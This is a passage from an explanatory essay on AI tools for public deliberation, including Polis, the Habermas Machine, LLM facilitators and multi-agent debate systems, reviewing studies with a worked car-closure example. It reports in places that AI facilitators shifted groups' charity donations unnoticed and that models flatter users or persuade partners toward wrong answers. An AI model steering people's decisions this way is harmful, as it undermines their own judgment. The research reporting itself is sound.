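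Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that over half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. This is good news for the county, but less so than it first appears, because high agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's sample, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People can also easily support an attractive project when the statement doesn't mention its cost. And an overall percentage can hide a group that objects. For example, the car closure in the invented vote above would have passed the 80% mark.

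Officials used the results. The county's elected head, Doug Gorman, told the Bowling Green Daily News (*What Could BG Be?*) that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. Apolitical reports that the county approached the federal government for funding on that basis. Eight volunteer groups, each covering a subject such as housing or public health, also spent part of 2025 going through the public's ideas.

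Their recommendations became Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went before the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. Its nine priority initiatives cover riverfront development, better local access to specialist care and the preservation of historic areas, all of which had been popular in the vote. The volunteer groups had formed before the vote and combined the public's ideas with their own, so it is hard to know what the map added to the plan.

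Jigsaw surveyed local leaders afterwards. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, 90% of them said they better understood what the community wanted, and on average they estimated that the report had saved 28 days of work. The time saving is plausible, since reading and sorting nearly 4,000 ideas by hand is slow. The improvement in understanding is self-reported, and nobody tested what the leaders had learned.

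### From free text back to votes

Jigsaw's next project, We the People, was a partnership with the polling organisation Napolitan Institute (2025). It recruited five people from every US congressional district, over 2,400 in all, to discuss freedom and equality. Participants began by writing in their own words, responded to each other's ideas, and voted on propositions that AI had generated from the conversations. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that over 90% of participants felt the summary represented their opinions and nearly 80% felt they better understood other people's views. The project aimed to produce a public declaration in July 2026 and, unlike the Bowling Green consultation, was not tied to a particular government decision.

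Later code from Jigsaw includes a "simulated jury", in which a language model predicts whether each participant would agree with a proposition. This makes it easy to compare far more propositions than anyone would want to vote on. But the model infers each vote from what the person wrote, so a prediction can be wrong in the same way as the reading of Grace's essay. Jigsaw suggests later polling real people on the propositions that do best.

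### What votes and extracted claims leave out

| Tool | What people provide | What the map keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Votes and short statements | How many agree, and who votes alike | The reasons for a vote |
| Talk to the City | Free text | Reasons, with quotations | People's views on anything they didn't mention |
| Sensemaker, 2025 version | Polis statements and votes | Themes by topic, and levels of agreement | The reasons for a vote, and which groups object |

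If a shopkeeper opposes the car closure because of trade and a commuter opposes it because of parking, their votes on the closure are identical. Polis can separate them only if someone has submitted statements about trade and parking and both people have voted on them. Even then, the matrix doesn't record that the shopkeeper opposes the closure because of trade, so the council might improve the parking without realizing that this doesn't address the shopkeeper's objection.

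Talk to the City would keep both explanations if the model interpreted them correctly. It would be much less reliable for estimating how many people hold each view. If 40 people out of 500 wrote about parking, the other 460 might disagree, not care, or not have thought of it. The model also merges claims that it classifies as the same, and a bad merge can remove a distinction that mattered to the people who made it. Researchers have measured several such distortions in AI summaries of opinions.

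The two approaches can check each other. A model can extract claims from what people write, and the same people can then vote on them, as in We the People. The votes show how many people share a reason, and people can reject a claim that misstates their view. For each claim that divides people, the organisers could also ask, "If you changed your mind about this, would you change your mind about the closure?" People would be guessing about themselves, but their answers would help separate likely cruxes from claims that only show which side someone is on.

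## What happens when a language model mediates between people?

Polis and Talk to the City describe what people think and leave them to reach an agreement themselves. A language model can also draft the agreement by collecting everyone's views and writing a group statement, which is meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The best-known such system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with over 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

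The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as its developers read him, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. In the experiments, however, participants never spoke to each other. Each dealt privately with the system, as in caucus mediation, where a mediator meets the parties separately before proposing a text.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

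A round on one question takes about 15 minutes, usually with five people.

1. Each person writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most give a position and a reason.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
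5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each person writes a critique of the selected statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the winning first version and the winning revision.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The drafting model learned from statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from earlier participants' rankings. For each person, the predicting model gives every candidate a number *r*, its reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, the chance that the person prefers statement *a* to statement *b* is:

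P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Two candidates with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and a reward higher by 1 raises a candidate's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the model until its rewards fit the choices people made. Sorting the candidates by their rewards for each person then gives that person's predicted ranking.

The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Suppose seven people rank statements A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Five people prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. The Schulze method resolves this by allowing one statement to beat another through a chain of majorities, where a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. A beats C because the chain from A to C through B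 has a strength of 5, while C's direct majority over A is only 4. A also beats B, because its direct majority is 5 and the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 4. A therefore wins.

The method also stops near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates. Suppose three of five people prefer each of three near-copies to a fourth statement, but each person ranks a different near-copy first. The other two people rank the fourth statement first. If only first choices counted, the fourth statement would win with two votes. In pairwise comparisons, each near-copy beats it by three to two.

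### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The comparison also left out the critiques, so it covers only first drafts.

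The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged them clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The article's summary also reports that the machine's statements were seen as fairer, but the panel's ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

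Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people chose the revised statement over the first version 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision only because they had put work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the system that was given the critiques with statements from one that was not. These people preferred the statements that used their critiques.

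### Do groups become less divided?

Participants rated their positions on claims such as "Taxes are too high" before and after each session. The researchers scored group agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Scores rose by 6 to 9 points on average, so groups became less divided. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching sides in roughly every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39% in the first set.

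Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups became no less divided, so merely seeing other opinions doesn't explain the effect. But these people could not reply to each other either, so the experiment doesn't show that mediation works better than a conversation. The effect may not depend on AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

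The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to match the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. It met for three weekly sessions in 2023, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change.

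These shifts could mean that deliberation helped people reach shared conclusions, or that the model nudged them. The researchers found no significant link between the direction a group's statements leaned and the direction its members moved, which is some evidence against a nudge. However, no comparison group considered the same nine questions without the machine, so some of the movement could have come from just thinking about them.

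### What happens to minority views?

A system that seeks endorsement could ignore small minorities, because it can win most votes without them. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues turned each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree" and scored each text by its position along the line. They then treated each group statement's score as a weighted average of the group members' scores and estimated how much weight the minority's opinions received.

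Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, presumably because minority members had used their critiques to object. People's positions still moved more often towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

This is good evidence that the system did not ignore minorities, but the method measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no. Even that measurement is approximate, since the scores for individual opinions correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings. A statement could also give a minority its full weight on this scale while leaving out the reason its members cared about most.

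### Does seeming objective change the result?

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design, including the choice of ranking method and the tuning of the models. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their point that different procedures "can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs".

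This is easy to demonstrate. Suppose the predicting model gives two statements these rewards:

| Statement | Each of four people | Fifth person | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 |

A rule that maximises total reward picks X, as does a vote based on rankings, by four to one, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks Y. Participants who see only the winning statement cannot tell that another reasonable rule would have picked a different one.

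The developers defend their system most fully in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler et al., 2026), an essay for a symposium at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay presents the separate voting rule as a strength because organisers can inspect it and replace it, for example with one that gives minorities more weight. It also proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes.

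Both measures would make the choices more visible, but neither would show whether trust in the machine's neutrality affected what people endorsed. Participants in the standard procedure knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra suggests investigating whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from a human or an AI. Switching the labels on some statements would be a simple way to test this.

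The AI label could also put people off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join deliberation facilitated by AI, particularly if they were already sceptical of the technology. The survey did not test actual AI output, so it can't show whether respondents would have disliked the statements an AI wrote.

### Should agreement be the goal?

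Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine misreads Habermas. On this reading, Habermas expects people to enter a discussion open to agreement but regards consensus as "unattainable", and a good discussion may end without it. The machine, however, always returns a statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar objection from the researcher Volpe and concludes that endorsement alone does not show that deliberation went well. Participants also need to be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them.

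The developers reply that people can find common ground without holding the same opinion. People may endorse a statement because it describes a range of views fairly, and Tessler's essay says that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The essay also describes the statements as proposals that people can criticise or reject, which answers Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine treats its final statement as closed to further debate.

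The reply is a better description of what the system could do than of what it learned to do. Its training rewarded statements that people endorsed and did not require those statements to include remaining disagreements. A ranked vote produces a winner even if everyone dislikes all the candidate statements, so organisers would have to check the endorsement ratings to know whether there was any agreement. The essay itself warns that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

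Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with each other. They write twice and evaluate statements twice, always in private, so nobody has to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. Sætra adds that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more.

Private mediation has advantages too. It reduces social pressure and prevents confident speakers from taking up all the time. According to Tessler's essay, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and often reported learning about other views. The essay acknowledges that people may lose trust and empathy without direct contact, but leaves open how much that loss would matter. It also suggests that a human facilitator could use the machine only to produce drafts. None of the UK experiments included a group that talked freely, so they cannot show how much is lost when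 participants are kept apart.

Two further limitations would remain even if the participants could talk to each other. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, object to ignoring differences in how much people stand to lose. The simulated election gives all participants' votes equal weight, even if the decision could put some of them out of work. Organisers could give some votes more weight, but somebody would have to decide who had more at stake. The machine also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

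### Facilitating a live conversation

A live facilitator avoids the isolation by joining a conversation already under way. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested such facilitators in two studies with 879 people, run in November 2025. Groups of three decided how to divide real donations totaling $7,200 among charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

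The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same simple instructions. The second used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one round it summarised the discussion. In another it watched for problems, such as premature agreement, and asked questions. In a third round the group had no facilitator.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either study. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median group in the first round scored 91 out of 100 after its discussion. The result is therefore weak evidence of how facilitation would affect groups with a serious conflict.

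Participants preferred having a facilitator anyway, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because the transcripts don't support it. In the second study, the balance of messages between members was almost the same with a facilitator as without one, and groups sent slightly fewer messages (14 per round instead of 15). The summarising facilitator wrote more than the three people combined, at 186 words per round compared with 128. After each round, participants also rated how heard they felt, averaging 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one.

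The facilitators also changed how groups divided the budget. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, those with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget, and those with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities under two strategies, which raises the chance of a false positive, but the reported p-value was below 0.001 and would remain significant after correction for 18 comparisons.

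The transcripts suggest that the allocations changed because facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal seem like a natural starting point. The new allocations were not necessarily worse, because the task had no correct answer. The concern is that a supposedly neutral summary changed a financial decision without anyone intending it, and that the change did not show up in the agreement scores.

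### When each person knows something different

Facilitation may matter more when people need each other's information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose which of three job candidates had the most "exceptional" ratings. All members of a group saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that nobody else had. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew.

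The facilitator, GPT-5, wasn't given the ratings or the answer. After new messages, one copy of the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for helpfulness: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, another copy wrote the message. Some groups had one facilitator that wrote to everybody, some had a private facilitator for each member, and the rest had none.

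| Result | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private ratings of the best candidate mentioned, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Odds of a unanimous vote, relative to no facilitator | 1 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Both kinds of facilitation raised the success rate by 24 percentage points, but with 46 groups in each condition, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The shared facilitator led people to reveal significantly more private information about the best candidate. Groups with private facilitators did not reveal significantly more, but they spent about half as much of the discussion repeating ratings everyone already had. Even with the shared facilitator, groups mentioned fewer than half of the private ratings that favoured or counted against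 the best candidate.

Some of the improvement may have come just from getting members to agree. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate, so persuading one holdout could turn a failure into a success without bringing out any new information. Córdova and colleagues found exploratory evidence that private facilitators helped in roughly this way, by turning what the group already knew into a unanimous correct vote.

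Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that private facilitators told each member something different. But people with and without facilitators rated the discussion itself similarly, even though facilitation led to better decisions. In the charity studies, people preferred a process that did not measurably improve agreement. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a facilitator is helping.

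### Agreement without a map

The hiring groups could succeed by agreeing because one candidate was the best. A contested public question often has no best answer, and people may need to understand a disagreement before they can decide what to do about it. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine, which produces a single statement, with Polis, which shows "the geometry of disagreement".

In the invented vote on the car closure, about three quarters of each group agreed that the city should try a closure before deciding. A mediator seeking endorsement might well propose a trial, which could be sensible. But the resident and the shopkeeper could both endorse it without discovering that their disagreement is about trade, or learning what result would change either person's mind.

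The Habermas Machine already collects much of the material needed to map a disagreement, since people give reasons in their opinions and objections in their critiques. It uses this material to predict which texts each person will endorse, but finding a crux requires predicting which claim a person's conclusion depends on.

Organisers could also have the mediator write a statement that describes people's disagreement, then ask participants how accurate it is rather than how strongly they endorse it. The resident and the shopkeeper could both give such a statement full marks while still disagreeing about the closure.

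## How does a group of AI agents build a map?

The Habermas Machine condenses people's opinions into a single statement. Other systems have AI agents speak for the different sides and record where they disagree. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, designed for policymakers and based on needs that United Nations stakeholders had expressed.

KITA AI has three main parts. An agent builder chooses the parties, a debate engine has them argue, and one or more report engines write up the result. Each part reads and adds to a shared transcript, so developers can replace one without rebuilding the others. The paper reports no test with users. The car-closure debate below was invented to illustrate how such a system works and was not produced by KITA AI.

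### Choosing the parties

The agent builder turns a description of the policy into a list of personas. A language model proposes which demographic differences matter and which system of values each persona holds, or the user supplies both.

For the car closure, the model might pick out how people travel and whether they live or work in the centre, which could produce a resident without a car, a shopkeeper, and a commuter from a village with no bus. These are reasonable choices, but none is likely to mention that some disabled people can't reach a clinic without driving. Later stages can't easily fix this omission, because the claims in the debate come from the personas. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues therefore want the list to include at least the prominent conflicting voices.

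*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) shows how the choice of parties can affect a debate. Two panels of AI personas discussed which patients should get scarce ventilators. Changing some members shifted attention towards legal risk, public trust and the distress of staff who feel they have acted wrongly. Four personas who sat on both panels ended up with different positions in each, although some of the difference could be chance, since a model's arguments vary from run to run. Both panels still favoured the same policy, a weighted lottery that never took a ventilator away from someone already using it, so the recommendations alone don't reveal how the debate changed.

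### Giving each agent values and evidence

If a prompt says only "you are a shopkeeper", the model has to fill in what the shopkeeper cares about. KITA AI gives each persona a demographic identity and an explicit ethical framework. *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more detailed personas, each defined by three to five values, the kinds of evidence it accepts, and how cautiously it reasons from that evidence. The system leaves out everything else because earlier research found that irrelevant details make persona prompts work less well.

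The shopkeeper persona might value the survival of small businesses, fairness to people whose income is at stake, and freedom to choose how to travel. It might accept sales records and other traders' experience as evidence but distrust forecasts. OmouAI also offers domain experts, who argue only from evidence, and devil's advocates, who only attack arguments.

KITA AI has an optional module that searches the web and adds what it finds to the policy description before the system creates any agents. The agents then start from the same background and differ in how they interpret it. A designer could instead give the shopkeeper agent the sales records and the resident agent the hospital data, so that they would have more to tell each other.

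### Setting the rules of debate

A free conversation between agents is hard to turn into a map because a reply may answer several points at once or none of them. KITA AI avoids some of this difficulty by putting every proposal in Toulmin's form. For example, a resident who says the air will be cleaner must also state the warrant, that health matters more than drivers' convenience.

The debate then follows a dialogue game, a set of rules for how participants may reply to each other. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews games in which participants try to persuade each other. Typical moves are making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, and conceding. In some games, every reply must either attack an earlier move or give way to it. In KITA AI, an objection must quote the argument it targets, and an agent that doesn't answer an objection concedes it.

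| Move | Agent | What the agent says | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resident | The city should close its centre, because the air will be cleaner and health matters more than drivers' convenience | None |
| 2 | Shopkeeper | Objection: shops will lose customers | Move 1 |
| 3 | Resident | Objection: shops in similar cities kept theirs | Move 2 |
| 4 | Shopkeeper | Nothing, and so concedes the objection | Move 3 |

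The links in the map come from the last column. Each objection becomes an attack on the argument it quotes, so the trade figures go beneath the claim about shops. The quotation shows which argument the agent meant to attack, but a separate check is needed to tell whether the objection weakens it.

Treating silence as a concession keeps the debate from going on forever. But the agent may have failed to think of a reply that any real shopkeeper would give, and the map would then wrongly show the point as settled.

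The tone of the instructions also affects how much agreement agents report. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 political and social questions, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group. Agents told to stress-test each other's positions reported it in 10% to 19%. Yet in every type of group, agents kept their original answer in over 90% of comparisons.

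Qian's agents gave their own answers instead of speaking for personas, so the percentages may not apply to a system like KITA AI. But the result suggests that a designer can make a question look contested or settled by changing a few words in a prompt. Recording each agent's position before and after the debate would help readers notice when this happens.

In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating model chooses several experts, perhaps an economist, a doctor and a traffic engineer for the car closure. Each expert answers the question with a main claim, and the experts then add supporting and attacking arguments up to three levels below it. The software drops any argument whose meaning is too similar to that of an argument on the level above or another reply to the same argument.

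This automates some of the merging that the Deliberatorium's moderators did by hand. It could also remove claims that belong on the map. For example, a measure of similarity may score "shops will keep their customers" and "shops will lose customers" as near-duplicates even though they contradict each other.

### Deciding which claims stand

KITA AI uses Dung's theory to work out which proposals survive the debate. The debate above produces the same attacks as the earlier worked example, so the closure survives. If the trade figures and the claim about shops had attacked each other, the most cautious calculation would have accepted nothing.

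When its agents can't agree, KITA AI reports the deadlock as a finding, along with each side's reasons, where many systems would call a vote or ask for another round. *Rashomon Memory* (2026), a design for the memory of AI agents, does the same. In its worked example, three perspectives all attack each other, none survives, and the system presents all three with the grounds for each attack. The design also requires attacks to be selective, because a perspective that attacks everything would turn every question into a deadlock. In KITA AI, too, an agent that objects too readily could make an easy decision look deeply divided.

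OmouAI and ARGORA give each argument a strength from 0 to 1 instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. An argument starts with a base score, *b*, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. Both systems can use a method called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters, v₁, v₂ and so on, into a single number, and does the same for the attackers:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

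Let S be the combined support and A the combined attack. The argument's final strength is then:

- b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if support is at least as strong as attack;
- b − b × (A − S) if attack is stronger.

Suppose the closure starts at OmouAI's neutral score of 0.5, and the other base scores are 0.8 for cleaner air, 0.5 for the priority of health, 0.7 for lost customers and 0.6 for the trade figures. The trade figures reduce the score for lost customers to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.28. The two supporting arguments have a combined score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The closure's final score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.28) = 0.81.

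ARGORA then cuts one argument's link at a time and recalculates, to find out which arguments decided the result:

| Argument removed | Strength of the closure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | |
| Shops in similar cities kept theirs | 0.60 | −0.21 |
| The air will be cleaner | 0.61 | −0.20 |
| Shops will lose customers | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Health matters more than drivers' convenience | 0.76 | −0.05 |

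The last row shows a flaw in the format. Each link joins only two arguments, so the calculation treats premises that depend on each other as independent reasons. As a result, the priority of health appears to hardly matter.

The ranking also depends on the base scores. If the trade figures had started at 0.5 instead of 0.6, cleaner air would have been the most influential argument. In ARGORA, the coordinating model assigns these scores. In OmouAI, a persona's score for a factual claim reflects the evidence it finds, and its score for a value claim reflects how well the claim fits its own values. In either case, the table shows what the calculation depends on, but a person's opinion may depend on something else, so finding that person's crux takes other methods.

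### Letting a person change the map

OmouAI lets its user join the debate. Suppose the user is a shopkeeper who types that those other cities had better buses. The model rewrites the message as a single argument and proposes an attack link to the trade figures. The shopkeeper can accept the link or move it, and states how confident they are on a five-level scale. If that confidence converts to a score of 0.5, the closure's score falls from 0.81 to about 0.7.

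Vasileiou and colleagues use calculation methods that ensure a user's contribution always moves the verdict in the intended direction. They hope that this, together with personas that argue back, will counter models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. However, the guarantee covers only the calculation, and the model's initial scores can still be wrong. If the model scored the trade figures too highly, the verdict will still be too favourable to the closure.

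Users who check where an argument belongs also do a small part of the work that students do when they build maps themselves. This might help users understand the dispute, but neither the OmouAI paper nor the KITA AI paper reports a user test.

### Reporting the result

KITA AI can produce several reports from one debate. Each report engine evaluates the proposals using a different value system, such as a philosophical tradition or the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. A report that totals the health benefits might favour the car closure, while one focused on the worst-off might include the objection that some people would be cut off from the clinic. The council would then see that its choice of values affects the answer.

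The system can also rerun past policy debates, with web searches limited to material from before the decision. Because a model's training data may include the real outcome, the system has an option to change the original situation and check whether the proposals change too. The paper reports no results from either procedure. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating any output as a consultation with the population, and say that domain experts must interpret the reasons it contains.

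A report could also include advice on what the council should do next. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) sort cases by whether the agents reach the same decision and whether they give similar reasons. They tested this on 600 social media comments that human annotators had rated for hate speech. Five agents decided whether to remove each comment. All were based on the same model, but they had different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression.

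| Agents' decisions | Agents' reasons | Default action | Comments | Mean human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.64 |
| Same | Different | Decide, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Different | Different | Look for more information | 382 | 0.75 |
| Different | Similar | Pass the case to people | 76 | 0.78 |

The last row is based on the idea that agents who describe a case the same way but decide it differently probably have different values. For example, a doctor and a driver might both expect cleaner air and longer journeys, yet disagree about the closure. More studies wouldn't help them agree. But if the resident talks only about air and the shopkeeper only about trade, it makes sense to look for more information first.

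The test gives only modest support for the scheme. People disagreed more about comments that divided the agents, but the gap between 0.75 and 0.78 is too small to show that the two kinds of division need different treatment. People also disagreed a good deal about the 24 comments in the top row, which the scheme would decide automatically. When Wawer and Chudziak used the categories to flag the most contested comments, 40% of the flags were correct, compared with 35% using only the similarity of reasons and 33% for random guessing.

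Agreement between agents can also result from a bad debate. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose measures of how a group reached its conclusion, for questions without an answer key, such as city planning. One checks whether the other agents keep moving towards the same participant's position. Another compares the largest single-round fall in disagreement with the total fall, so a group that agrees suddenly scores worse than one that converges gradually. These measures matched human judgments of the debates better than consensus did.

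Their measure of engagement is less suitable for mapping because it rewards agents that change position for good reasons. A persona that accurately represents shopkeepers who would never accept the closure would score zero.

### What do several agents add?

The council could also ask a single model to list the arguments on every side. Running a group of agents costs more, so it is worth doing only if the group adds something that one well-prompted model would miss.

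A map of a disagreement needs to include unstated premises, so finding them is a good test for a group of agents. In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 444 short arguments, each with two candidate premises, only one of which properly connected the reason to the claim. A single agent chose correctly 79% of the time. Two agents who each picked a premise and then debated were right 84% of the time when they spoke simultaneously and 87% when they spoke in turn. Debating in turn corrected 49 of the single agent's mistakes and introduced 15 new ones.

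When the researchers assigned the two agents opposite premises, accuracy fell to 70–72%, lower than with one agent. Agents defended weak premises too forcefully and sometimes persuaded their partners. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted a debate that ended without agreement as wrong.

This is also a concern for systems built on personas, because they tell agents what to defend. Speaking for shopkeepers is different from defending a wrong answer, and a map needs an agent to make the shopkeepers' case. But the result is a good reason not to let the same agents judge which arguments are sound. A designer could have personas supply the claims, then ask agents with no assigned side to fill in missing premises and check the links between claims.

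*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five agents with a vote among their independent answers, which takes much less computation. Ku and colleagues did not make this comparison. Across seven sets of test questions, the average accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B was 72% for one agent, 74% for the best form of debate and 77% for a vote alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

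They explain this with a simple model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds its peers' answers to it. Suppose an agent's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from its peers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average this adds 3 to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one, making the tally 6 to 4, which is still 60%. A single debate may raise or lower accuracy, but the expected accuracy doesn't change.

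The model assumes that agents count opinions and ignore the quality of the reasons, which debate is meant to use. Even so, the agents' measured accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Giving them different professional roles made no clear difference. With those roles, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions but worse on school mathematics.

Most later comparisons had similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four tasks. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, which used the same budget. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of agents had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of these the group did no better than a vote. Most of the nine studies were already sceptical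 of such groups, so the proportion may not be typical. In contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate scored 70.0% and voting 68.7% with a comparable amount of computing.

Using GPT-4o-mini, ARGORA beat both a single model and a three-way vote on four of seven tests, by about 2 to 6 percentage points. But the vote was a weak comparison because it matched only the number of experts, not the further arguments they wrote. Jin and colleagues also ran the model at its least random setting, where repeated answers are nearly identical, so voting adds little to a single answer.

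In theory, discussion should help most when agents have different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if they all start with the same information, talking can help them use it better but cannot add to it. The same paper reports a test of split evidence, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose one of four candidates. The facts that all five had favoured the wrong candidate, and each agent also had some of the facts that favoured the right one.

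Debate found the right candidate 18% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote at almost the same cost. But guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and a single copy of the model that was given all the facts was right 93% of the time. The agents rarely shared all the facts they had been given. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models may well share more. Still, a council that can give all its documents to one model has little reason to divide them among several.

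Debate can also produce false agreement. On ordinary test questions in the same study, the five agents were unanimous and wrong after debating 16% of the time, compared with 2% for five independent answers. A map drawn from the end of such a debate would show no dispute, so a system should save each agent's opening arguments before the agents read one another's.

Most of these experiments measured whether agents got the right answer, but the car closure question has no answer key. A vote would produce a decision, not a map of the disagreement. Voting on which arguments to include would also be a mistake, because an argument that appears in only one of ten answers may be one that the other nine missed. None of these studies made a fairer comparison, which would be to ask one model for each party's arguments as many times as the group's budget allows, merge the lists, and check which of the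 group's claims are missing from the merged list.

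## What is lost when AI agents discuss an issue with each other?

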